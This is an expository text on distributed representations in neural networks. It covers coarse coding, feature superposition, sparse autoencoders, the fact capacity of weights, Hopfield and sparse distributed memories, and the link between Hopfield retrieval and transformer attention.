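Sets can also help where similar items need unrelated responses, as with spelling and meaning. "Cat" and "cot" look alike but mean very different things. Hinton and colleagues describe a network with a middle layer in which each unit responds to a set of words, chosen by spelling. Each of these units sends input to every semantic feature that appears in the meaning of any of its words. A semantic feature becomes active only if all the active middle units support it. The correct features always pass this test. A wrong one passes only if, by chance, every active unit's set contains some other word with that feature. The probability of this is

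f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

where p is the proportion of words that have the feature, w is the number of words in each set, and u is the number of middle units active for each word. If each word activates 10 units, each unit serves 40 words, and 1% of words have the feature, the probability is about 13 in a million. The middle layer then needs only a quarter as many units as there are words. If 20% of words have the feature, the error is almost certain. So a distributed code can give similar items very different effects, but only when each semantic feature belongs to few words and a threshold replaces simple addition.

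### A memory for facts

Touretzky and Hinton (1988), in *A Distributed Connectionist Production System*, used coarse coding in a network that applies explicit rules to stored facts. Each fact is a sequence of three letters from an alphabet of 25, such as (F A B), which gives 15,625 possible facts. The network's working memory has 2,000 on-off units. Each unit has a random list of six letters for each of the three positions and responds to any fact whose letters are all in the lists for their positions, which makes 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, facts. About 28 units respond to any given fact, and the network stores the fact by switching them all on.

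Two facts with no letters in common share less than one unit on average, while two that differ by one letter share about seven. After Touretzky and Hinton stored (F A B) and (F C D), 55 units were on. These included all the units for both facts. No other fact had more than 42% of its units on, and the average over all possible facts was 2.7%. An observer who counts a fact as present when at least 75% of its units are on would therefore identify only the two stored facts.

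How many facts the memory can hold depends on how similar they are. It can hold about 20 randomly chosen facts before some unstored fact has 75% of its units on. If the facts differ only in their last letter, storing five is enough to turn on 86% of an unstored fact's units. It is then unclear whether (F A P) is present, though (G S Q) is still clearly absent. Deleting a fact also interferes with others because it switches off units they need. A stored fact keeps only about 28% of its units after five facts that each share two letters with it are deleted, compared with about 95% after five random deletions.

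In this memory, a fact's strength varies by degrees, but its content doesn't. In another part of the network, which selects facts for a rule to use, 15 units for (F A B) and 10 for (G K Q) can be on together for a while. This state partially represents both facts, since there is no intermediate fact for it to represent. A model with a separate number for each fact could record these strengths, but it would also need to include the overlaps between facts to predict which ones would weaken when another was deleted.

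Touretzky and Hinton gave each rule 40 units of its own instead of using coarse coding. Two rules can have nearly identical conditions and opposite actions, such as adding (H H H) to memory and deleting it. If these rules shared most of their units, those units would both excite and inhibit the units for (H H H), and the effects would cancel out. Having 40 units protects a rule against damage, but not sharing them keeps the rule as separate from the others as a particulate model would require. The network ran a loop of six rules overnight and applied more than 1,000 rules in succession without an error. Touretzky and Hinton suggested that a later version might use separate units for conditions and actions, so that similar rules could share condition units and still have opposite actions.

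## How many items can share the same units

Any network whose items share units is limited both in how many items it can represent and in how many can be active together. It can represent far more items than it has units, as long as few are active at once. Touretzky and Hinton's memory, for example, had a pattern for each of 15,625 facts but could hold only about 20 randomly chosen facts at a time.

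Patterns can share units without interfering with each other if they are orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated or, in geometric terms, at right angles. The rose and steak patterns were orthogonal, so they could share all their sight units. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that single neurons in both brains and artificial networks respond to several kinds of features, where a feature is any property of the input that a network represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that this can happen without interference. If two features have orthogonal patterns that don't line up with individual neurons, each neuron responds to both, but a suitable readout still recovers each feature perfectly.

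However, m units have room for only m orthogonal patterns. If a network represents more features than that, some of their patterns have to overlap.

### Nearly orthogonal patterns

Suppose each feature has a random pattern over m units, scaled to length 1. To check whether a feature is active, a readout multiplies the current activity by the feature's pattern, element by element, and adds up the products. If only that feature is active, at strength 1, the result is 1. If only some other feature is active at that strength, the result is the overlap between the two patterns. The products are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel, and the typical overlap is 1/√m, or 0.01 with 10,000 units.

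If 50 other features are active, the readout includes 50 of these overlaps. Their signs vary too, so their total grows only with the square root of their number and is typically √50 × 0.01, or about 0.07. The readout should be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, so a threshold of 0.5 is seven times the typical noise. A network could check a million features and make a mistake on fewer than one input in a million, although every unit takes part in all million patterns.

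This depends on sparse activity, meaning only a small share of the features are active at any moment. The table shows how the same network behaves as more features become active.

| Other features active | Typical noise | False alarms among a million absent features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | almost never any |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 200 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 13,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 310,000 |

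Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives a general rule for random patterns. For n features, of which k are active, every readout is within ε of the correct value, except with probability δ, if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

With a million features, 50 of them active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 7,600 units. A billion features would need only about 10,400, but increasing the number of active features from 50 to 100 would double the number of units needed.

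Vompa's rule covers typical combinations of features. In an unlucky set of 50, the features might all overlap with the same readout in the same direction, and their contributions would then add up in proportion to k instead of √k. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that simple readouts of this kind work for every combination only if the number of units grows almost as fast as k². With more elaborate methods, which search for a small set of features that would explain the activity, the number of units again needs to grow only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

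Garg and colleagues also show that two features can have very similar patterns and still be read out separately. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's readout and the other feature's pattern. Suppose the patterns for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A readout that used the cat pattern would pick up 80% of any "happy" activity. A readout of (1, −1.33) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", but it is longer than the cat pattern, so it amplifies any other noise by about two-thirds. Two beliefs with heavily overlapping patterns could likewise have separate effects, if the rest of the network had learned suitable weights.

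### A toy model of superposition

Random patterns show that overlapping storage can work, but not that training produces it. The current account of when it does comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list x of n feature values into the activity h of m units, with m smaller than n, and then to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

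x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the pattern for one feature, and the network uses the same pattern to store the feature and to read it out. The list b contains one adjustable constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was absent with probability S and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduced the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

added up over many examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

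When a network had two units for five features of different importance, the number it kept depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal patterns and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four features in two pairs, and the two features in each pair had opposite patterns. At 90%, it kept all five, with patterns that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

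Two opposing effects explain these results. Representing another feature reduces the loss from leaving it out, but adds interference with the others. In a network without the ReLU, this interference always increases the loss by at least as much as representing the extra feature reduces it. The ReLU changes this balance by removing negative interference when only one feature is active.

Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two features share one unit. The first feature sets the unit to +1 and the second sets it to −1, so the sign shows which is present. Errors occur only when both are present, because they cancel out and the network outputs zero for both. If each is present with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2p². A network that represented only the first feature and always output zero for the second would have an error of p. Sharing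 therefore reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005 when p = 0.05, but increases it when p is above 0.5. Without the ReLU, the best readout accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

As the data changed, the best arrangement sometimes shifted gradually and sometimes jumped. Five equally common features formed a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one rarer, its neighbours moved slightly closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs and left the fifth feature out. In a larger model, with 400 features and 30 units, features formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and other shapes. Many of these groups were orthogonal, which limited how many features could interfere with any one feature. Elhage and colleagues warn that this geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and may be partly specific to the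 toy model.

In their experiments with related features, the network gave features that tended to occur together orthogonal patterns if there was room, and similar patterns if there was not. When it had room for only one of two such features, a and b, it stored their sum and dropped the difference. This is blending, since no readout can then recover a and b separately. Blending occurred because the network lacked room and the features were correlated in the data; sharing units was not enough to cause it.

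Features that never occurred together could share a dimension, so they tended to receive opposite patterns. As in Olah's dense code, an overlap here need not reflect anything the features have in common. Real language models may also contain overlaps between related features. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar patterns, so each helps the network recover the other. The same overlap could be unhelpful in a sentence about Christmas in July.

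### Larger networks and less interference

If language models store features in overlapping patterns, models with more units should have less interference and make better predictions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined this idea in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, first using a version of the toy model in which some features were more common than others. They controlled how many features the network stored by changing how strongly training shrank or enlarged its weights.

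In weak superposition, the network represents the most common features with little interference and ignores the rest. The loss then comes from the ignored features, so it depends on how common they are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of units. With α at 1.2, doubling the number of units reduces the loss by only about 13%.

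In strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from interference. Squared errors depend on squared overlaps, which are about 1/m for m units, so doubling the number of units halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this for many distributions of features, but the loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the rest (α above about 1.5).

They then analysed four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature. The token's pattern was its row in the final weight matrix, which turns the model's activity into a prediction of the next token. The models have more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so these patterns must overlap. The average squared overlap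 was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

The match is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues caution that it does not identify what causes the loss to fall in the whole network. The overlap measurements cover only the last weight matrix, and they depend on treating tokens as the features. Random patterns also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so finding that value alone doesn't show that training reduced interference. Larger language models usually have more layers and more units per layer, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from how those layers process information. A stronger test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the measured interference predicted the change in loss.

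### What sparse autoencoders recover

Elhage and colleagues knew the features in their toy model because they had created them. In a language model, researchers have to find the features, and one common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on recordings of the language model's activity. It usually has many more units than the layer it is trained on, and it learns to rebuild each recorded pattern as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. Researchers hope this collection will match the language model's features.

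This might work because the autoencoder is restricted to a few patterns at a time. Suppose a model has one feature for cats and another for cars. An autoencoder could rebuild the same activity from two mixtures, "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", but it would then need both mixtures for a text about cats. With separate patterns, it would need only the cat pattern, so the restriction favours separate patterns. If cats and cars nearly always appeared together, however, one mixture could do the job of two patterns, and the autoencoder might learn that mixture instead.

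The best-known success is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes three kinds of evidence that the feature represents the bridge. The feature activated for mentions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

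Other tests are less encouraging. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs they tested found only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. On activity from real models, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had constrained either the patterns or their activations to random values:

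| Test | Trained autoencoders | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing behaviour by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar gap between rebuilding activity and finding features. It compared the features found by sparse autoencoders with known concepts, such as the word "actor" as the subject of a sentence. Ordinary sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activity well, but their features matched the concepts less closely than the features of autoencoders trained with the concepts as a guide.

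The Golden Gate Bridge result is still good evidence that this pattern tracks the bridge and affects what the model writes. But a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, even when the score comes from editing features. A feature for the bridge is also not a belief about it, because the same feature could be active whether the model treats the bridge as orange or blue.

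### How many facts the weights can hold

The limits described so far apply to patterns of activity. A network's weights store the facts it is not currently using, and there are many more weights than units. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights.

In the rose and steak example, each association added its own contribution to the same weights. When a network stores many facts this way, the cue for fact i, a pattern kᵢ scaled to length 1, produces

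vᵢ + Σ vⱼ(kⱼ·kᵢ)

where vᵢ is the pattern for that fact's answer, the sum covers all the other facts, and kⱼ·kᵢ is the overlap between two cues. The first term is the correct answer and the second is interference.

With random patterns over d units on each side, two cues typically overlap by 1/√d, and so do two answers. Each other fact therefore adds noise of about 1/d to the readout of a possible answer, and N facts together add about √N/d. With d at 1,000, storing 10,000 facts causes noise of about 0.1, against a signal of 1. If the cues had to be exactly orthogonal, there would be room for only 1,000 facts. Allowing some overlap thus increases capacity. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) notes that random overlapping patterns let a network store nearly as many facts as it has parameters, and that strictly orthogonal ones do not achieve the best possible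 capacity. (A different limit applies to Hopfield networks, which must settle into a complete stored pattern.)

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, extended this analysis to multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a language model that earlier research identified as its main store of facts. They constructed networks that store a number of facts proportional to W/log W, where W is the number of parameters. This is close to the best possible rate, because each parameter holds a limited amount of information and picking one answer from a longer list takes more information. Interference is worse when many facts have similar cues or similar answers. The right answer must also win by more than a tiny margin, because the rest of the model supplies noisy cues.

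Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured capacity in small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They generated random facts with the same form as "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the narrowest network that could learn every one. For N facts, the width it needed was about

2.76 ln(N + 81) − 10.1

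When the number of facts increased from 45 to 49,920, the width increased only from about 3 to about 19. At a width of about 19, the network had 4,617 parameters outside its table of entities and relations.

Most of the storage is in that table, which has a separate list of numbers for each of the 16,640 entities and, at the largest size, contained 99% of all parameters. Picking one entity out of 16,640 takes about 14 bits, so the 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits of information. The whole network had about 321,000 parameters, which is about 2.2 bits per parameter, or between six and seven parameters per fact. For all six datasets with at least 1,560 facts, the network stored between 2.0 and 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues compare this with earlier estimates of about 2 bits (Allen-Zhu and Li) and 3.6 bits (Morris and colleagues). Although the width grew very slowly, the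 total number of parameters grew roughly in proportion to the amount of information.

The experiment is weaker evidence about sharing. Each entity's list of numbers mainly serves the few facts that involve that entity, so most of the storage was more local than in a layer where every fact affects every weight. Basareh and colleagues did find another kind of sharing when the facts were related. If "A is a sibling of B" always came with "B is a sibling of A", or if one fact followed from two others, the network could learn the same number of facts with fewer units. They saw this only after carefully tuning the training process.

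These results weaken the inference that distributed storage produces blended beliefs. Two beliefs could share every neuron and connection, and a person could still give a distinct, correct answer about each. A particulate model might be adequate to describe those answers. Unlike in a particulate model, though, the items would interfere with each other when too many were active at once, when their cues were very similar, or when the network was nearly full. Even if two items can be read separately, changing one may affect the other, because learning a new fact alters weights that the old facts still use.

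## How a network retrieves a memory from part of its content

The physicist John Hopfield showed in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) how a network of very simple units can complete a partial or faulty cue without checking its memories one by one. His example was a library reference. Given only "& Wannier, (1941)", a good memory should supply the other author, the journal and the page, and an ideal one would do so even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

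Hopfield proposed that the state of a network can change like a ball that rolls downhill and stops in the nearest valley. The memories are the valley floors, and a partial cue is a starting point on the slope above one of them. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, points out that other researchers had already built associative memories and networks with feedback. Hopfield combined the two in one model and gave a simple proof that its activity must settle.

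### Hopfield's network

Every unit connects to every other unit, and each has an activation of +1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but noted that +1 and −1 allow the network to store about twice as much.) To store a pattern, the network adds to each weight the product of the two units' values in that pattern. With several patterns, the weight between units i and j is therefore

wᵢⱼ = Σ ξᵢξⱼ

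where ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a pattern and the sum covers all the patterns. No unit connects to itself. This is the Hebb rule from the rose and steak example, applied within one set of units instead of between two.

To retrieve a pattern, the network starts from the cue and updates one unit at a time, in random order. Each unit becomes +1 if its total weighted input is positive, becomes −1 if the input is negative, and stays the same if the input is zero. Retrieval ends when no further updates would change any unit.

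Suppose that eight units store two patterns:

A = (+ + + + − − − −)

B = (+ + − − + + − −)

Units 1 and 2 have the same sign in both patterns, so the weight between them is +2. Unit 1 has the opposite sign from units 7 and 8 in both patterns, so its weight to each is −2. Units 1 and 3 agree in A but not in B, so the two contributions cancel and the weight is 0. Unit 1's weights to the remaining units are also 0.

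Now flip the first unit of A, which gives the cue (− + + + − − − −). The input to unit 1 is

(+2)(+1) + (−2)(−1) + (−2)(−1) = +6

so unit 1 switches back to +1. The input to every other unit has the same sign as that unit's current activation, so nothing else changes, whatever the order of the updates. The network has restored A.

Hopfield proved that this process must stop by defining a quantity called the energy:

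E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ is the current activation of unit i and the sum covers every pair of different units in both orders. The energy is low when units with a positive weight between them agree and units with a negative weight disagree. When one unit changes, the energy changes by

ΔE = −(new value − old value) × input

A unit changes only to match the sign of its input, so each change lowers the energy. The energy falls from −12 to −24 when the network restores A. Because the network has finitely many states, it eventually reaches one whose energy no single unit's change can lower.

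The proof requires each pair of units to have the same weight in both directions, which real neurons need not have. It also requires units to update one at a time, because a network that updates them all at once can alternate forever between two states. Symmetric weights are not strictly necessary for this kind of memory, however. When Hopfield simulated 30 units with random, asymmetric weights, they still usually settled into one of a few stable states, although they sometimes cycled or wandered among similar ones. Experiments on the hippocampus and elsewhere have to test whether real brain circuits settle into attractors.

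### Ambiguous cues

The cue (+ + − − − − − −) differs from A in two units and from B in two, but the network always ends at one or the other, depending on the order in which its units update. Units 1, 2, 7 and 8 have the same values in A and B, and they stay as they are. The network ends at A if unit 3 or 4 is the first of the others to update, and at B if unit 5 or 6 is first.

The rose and steak network behaves differently because its output is a plain weighted sum. A sight that is 60% rose and 40% steak produces the smell pattern (−1, −0.2, +1, +0.2), a mixture of the two smells in the same proportions. Hopfield made this comparison and attributed the difference to the threshold in his units, which forces each unit to take a definite value. Both networks store their memories on top of one another in the same weights, so whether a mixed cue produces a blend depends on the retrieval rule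 as well as on the storage.

Retrieval also fails gradually as cues get worse. Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units. When the cue had at most five wrong units, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. With 12 wrong units, it did so only 20% of the time. Larger networks tolerate more damage to the cue. When Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in 400 units and flipped 28% of the units in one of them, the network recovered it perfectly.

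### When similar memories merge

A and B are orthogonal, so they are easy to keep apart. To test similar memories, Hopfield stored seven random patterns in 100 units and added an eighth that closely resembled one of the seven. The table compares his results with a simple calculation for units with values of +1 and −1. It covers only the units on which the two similar memories differ. The second column is the combined input from those two memories, which keeps each of these units at its stored value, and the third is the typical noise from the other six.

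| Units that differ | Input from the two similar memories | Noise from the other six | Hopfield's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58 | 24 | both memories usually stable |
| 20 | 38 | 24 | usually separate, but shifted |
| 10 | 18 | 24 | often fused into one |

If two memories differ on d units, each of those units receives opposite inputs from the two memories, and these nearly cancel. What remains is 2d − 2. (With Hopfield's 1 and 0 the noise is relatively larger, so the calculation is only a guide to his results.)

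When the two memories fuse, the network keeps what they have in common, and the other six memories help determine the units on which they differ. This is blending in the strict sense, because the network can no longer retrieve either original. The fusion depends on noise from the other six memories as well as on similarity. Without that noise, both memories would be stable as long as they differed on at least two of the 100 units. A larger network also makes similar memories easier to separate. In a network of 10,000 units with the same number of memories, the input separating two memories that differed on 10% of the units would be about 2,000, against noise of about 245.

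### What happens when the network is full

Even unrelated memories interfere if there are too many. In a network of N units, a stored pattern gives each unit an input of about N in the right direction, and each of the other random patterns adds noise of about √N. With p patterns in all, the total noise is about √(pN), so its size relative to the signal depends on the number of patterns per unit, p/N.

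Hopfield estimated from simulations of 30 and 100 units that recall becomes unreliable at about 0.15 patterns per unit. With 100 units and five patterns, nearly every pattern was stable. With 15 patterns, about half led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into something quite different. In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (1985), Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate that the limit for very large networks is about 0.138.

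At this limit, the noise alone would flip only about 0.4% of the units in a stored pattern. But each wrong unit weakens the pattern's signal and adds to the noise on the other units, which causes further errors. Just below the limit, this feedback stops when about 1.5% of the units are wrong. A network of 1,000 units can store about 138 random patterns, with around 15 errors in each when it is full. If every unit must be right, the limit is about N/(2 ln N), or 72 patterns for the same network.

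Above 0.138 stored patterns per neuron, the feedback doesn't stop, and no stable state remains close to any stored pattern. The network loses all its memories at once, including the ones it learned first. It still settles, but into states that don't identify any particular memory. Overload differs from the fusion of two similar memories, which can leave the others intact.

Some information survives even severe overload. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units, and none of them was stable. But the units initially changed more slowly when he started the network from a stored pattern than from a new one, and this difference was usually enough to tell the two apart. An outside mechanism could therefore have recognised the stored patterns as familiar, even though the network could no longer recall them. Hopfield also found that keeping every weight between −3 and +3 prevented recall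 from collapsing. New patterns then gradually displace old ones, so the network retains only recent ones.

Dehghani stresses that the limit of 0.138 patterns per unit applies to random patterns stored with the Hebb rule, not to associative memory in general. Other learning rules can store up to about one pattern per unit. Beliefs are not random patterns, so the figure is little help in estimating how many beliefs a brain could hold.

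### Stable patterns that nobody stored

A Hopfield network also has stable states that were never among its inputs. The simplest are the opposites of the stored patterns, because reversing every unit leaves the energy unchanged. Others combine several memories. Suppose that the eight-unit network also stores

C = (+ − + − + − + −)

The majority value of A, B and C at each unit gives the pattern (+ + + − + − − −), which matches each of the three on six of the eight units. This pattern is also stable, but its valley is shallower, with an energy of −12 compared with −20 for each stored pattern.

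Storing C also makes A harder to retrieve. Given the same damaged cue, (− + + + − − − −), the network restores A if unit 1 updates before unit 8. If unit 8 updates first, it switches to +1, and the network stops at (− + + + − − − +), a mixture of A with the opposites of B and C.

In a large network, a mixture of three random patterns gives each unit the value it has in at least two of them. The mixture differs from any one pattern only where the other two both disagree with it, which happens at a quarter of the units. It therefore matches each pattern on 75% of the units, whereas unrelated patterns match on 50%. Kanerva's *Fully Distributed Representation* adds a second memory that stores a clean copy of every valid pattern and recovers all three by finding the copies that match the mixture better than chance. A Hopfield network by itself has no such mechanism, so if it settles into a mixture,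 it stays there.

Amit and colleagues found that, for random patterns, mixtures disappear as a network fills up. Three-way mixtures are stable only below about 0.03 patterns per unit, because the noise from additional memories removes these shallow valleys long before it removes the memories themselves. (A, B and C are exactly orthogonal, so they don't create this noise.) With 20 patterns in 1,000 units, there are 1,140 ways to choose three patterns and eight ways to combine each three with their opposites, so the network has more than 9,000 possible three-way mixtures. The 20 original patterns are also stable, so a network that produces a mixture hasn't lost the memories in it, and a better cue would retrieve them.

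In 1986 Hinton and colleagues concluded that there is "no sharp distinction between genuine memory and plausible reconstruction". On their account, a genuine memory is a pattern that is stable because the network changed its weights when that pattern occurred, while a confabulation is stable because of the weight changes that stored several other patterns. The network settles into both in the same way, and the person remembering may be unable to tell them apart.

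The mixture of A, B and C is a confabulation in this sense. It supports the claim that recall and confabulation can be the same process, but not necessarily that they are indistinguishable. The mixture had a higher energy than the real memories, and Hopfield's overloaded network responded differently to familiar patterns. A larger system that detected such differences might be able to label some of its reconstructions as doubtful. How often people can do this is a question for research on false memory.

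### Sparse distributed memory

Confabulations can also be useful. If the stored patterns are imperfect copies of the same thing, a combination of them may be more accurate than any one copy. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (1992) describes a memory that works this way, which the computer scientist Pentti Kanerva designed and proposed as a model of human long-term memory.

Kanerva's memory has addresses, like an ordinary computer's, but each is 1,000 binary digits (bits) long, which makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses, far too many to build. His example has a million physical locations, each with a random, fixed address, so a cue almost never matches one of them exactly. The memory therefore uses every location whose address is close enough to the cue:

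1. The memory compares the cue with all the locations' addresses and activates those that differ from it in at most 447 bits. Two random addresses differ in about 500, so this selects only about 445 of the million locations.
2. To store a word of 1,000 bits, every active location updates 1,000 counters, one for each bit. A counter goes up by one if its bit is 1 and down by one if it is 0.
3. To retrieve a word, the memory activates the locations near the new cue and adds up their counters for each bit. The result is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise.

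If the cue is the address used for storage, it activates the same 445 locations, and their contributions all favour the correct bits. Any other stored word shares about 0.2 active locations with it on average. With 10,000 stored words, each bit therefore receives about 2,000 stray contributions, which are as likely to be positive as negative. By Kanerva's formula, the typical noise is about 53, against a signal of 445, so errors are extremely unlikely.

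If the cue has 100 wrong bits, it activates only about a quarter of the original locations. The signal is then roughly twice the noise, so the retrieved word has between 1% and 2% of its bits wrong instead of 10%. A word can serve as its own address, and in that case the memory can use the first result as a new cue. The second result is almost certain to be perfect. (These figures use a normal approximation.)

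Kanerva also stored nine noisy versions of a 256-bit picture of a circle, each with about 20% noise, but never the clean circle. He then gave the memory a tenth noisy version as a cue and used each result as the next cue. After two steps, the output was an almost clean circle. The noisy versions had activated many of the same locations, so the counters there combined their bits as in a majority vote. If each bit in each copy is wrong one time in five, a majority vote among nine copies gets a bit wrong only 2% of the time.

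The same pooling would make the memory bad at recalling one unusual dog among many ordinary ones, because the counters don't indicate whether a variation is an error or a fact worth keeping.

Kanerva's sparse distributed memory has about the same capacity per counter as a Hopfield network has per weight, but it is easier to expand. A Hopfield network for 1,000-bit patterns has exactly 1,000 units, so it can store only about 138 random patterns. A sparse distributed memory can have any number of locations. With a million, it could hold about 96,000 patterns if one wrong bit in a thousand were acceptable, though Kanerva recommends storing no more than 10,000 to 50,000 so that it can still retrieve them from noisy cues.

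### Sharper competition between memories

Another way to reduce interference is to give closer matches more weight in retrieval. In the original Hopfield network, a memory's effect on the energy depends on the square of its match with the current state, and many poor matches together can outweigh a good one. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) replaces the square with a higher power, n. If one memory has a match of 80 and another has a match of 60, the first contributes 1.8 times as much as the second when n is 2, and 18 times as much when n is 10.

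The number of random patterns that such a network can store grows as N^(n−1), where N is the number of units. For a network of 100 units, the formula for recall without errors gives about 11 patterns when n is 2, 360 when n is 3 and 7,200 when n is 4.

The sharper networks need more storage as the number of patterns grows, which matters for Gabora's argument. A Hopfield network with 1,000 units combines all its patterns in about half a million weights. One standard way to build the sharper networks gives each pattern its own hidden unit and weights, so 10,000 patterns over 1,000 units require ten million weights. The patterns still overlap in the visible units, but their storage is as local as in the network of Jets and Sharks. Some of the improvement in keeping memories apart therefore comes from storing them separately.

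Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the approach to patterns whose elements can take any value. Their network replaces its current state with a weighted average of the stored patterns:

new state = Σ pᵢxᵢ

pᵢ = exp(βsᵢ) / Σ exp(βsⱼ)

Here xᵢ is a stored pattern and sᵢ is its match score, the sum of the products of its elements with the corresponding elements of the current state. The second formula is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The constant β, the sharpness, determines how strongly the average is weighted towards the best match.

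Suppose two memories have match scores of 0.9 and 0.7. The table shows their weights in the average, first if they are the only two memories and then if there are 1,000 others with a score of zero.

| Sharpness | Best match, alone | Second, alone | Best match, with 1,000 others | Second, with 1,000 others | All 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
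| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

With two stored memories and a sharpness of 1, the network outputs a blend of both. With the same memories and cue but a sharpness of 20, it outputs the first memory almost intact. When there are 1,000 other memories, the network needs a sharpness of about 8 before the best match outweighs all the others combined.

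The output can also serve as the next state, and repeated updates exaggerate these differences. For two patterns of length 1 that overlap by c, the result depends on β(1 − c). If β(1 − c) is below 2, the state moves to the midpoint between the patterns, regardless of which one it started closer to. If it is above 2, there are two stable states, one on each side of the midpoint, and they move closer to the stored patterns as β increases. For example, at a sharpness of β = 20, patterns with an overlap of 0.5 stay separate, but patterns with an overlap of 0.95 merge and would need a sharpness above 40 to separate.

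Ramsauer and colleagues proved more general results. If one pattern differs greatly from all the others, the network retrieves it with an error that shrinks exponentially as the sharpness or the difference increases. If several patterns resemble each other but differ from the rest, the network can settle near the average of that group. If no pattern stands out, it settles near the average of all the patterns.

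The same shared units can therefore blend memories or keep them intact, depending on how similar the memories are, how many the network stores for its size, and how sharp the softmax is. In the softmax network, blending affects only what is retrieved, not the stored patterns, so a sharper softmax or a better cue can still recover each memory. This is impossible once two memories have fused in a Hopfield network's weights.

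### Attention in language models

Ramsauer and colleagues showed that this retrieval formula is the same as the one for attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of a text. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores one token's query against the other tokens' keys, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the values. The query corresponds to the cue and the keys to the stored patterns. The sharpness is 1/√d for keys of d numbers, or 1/8 when d is 64. Training can still sharpen attention by making the queries and keys larger in magnitude, which increases the differences between scores.

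Attention can therefore range from copying one token's information to averaging over a whole text. Ramsauer and colleagues measured this in BERT, a 2018 language model, by counting how many tokens it took to make up 90% of the attention weight. In the early layers, many attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel) averaged over more than half the tokens. In the middle layers, some heads averaged over large groups and others over very small ones. Most heads fell between retrieving a single item and averaging over the whole text.

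The equivalence between a Hopfield update and attention is exact only under certain conditions. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) specifies a single attention head without learned transformations of its inputs. In a trained transformer, keys and values usually differ, so the model looks up one pattern and returns another. The transformer also makes only one update per layer, whereas *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) defines retrieval as repeating the update until the state is very close to a stored pattern. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the result includes some of every other pattern. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* shows that other weighting functions can retrieve a pattern exactly.

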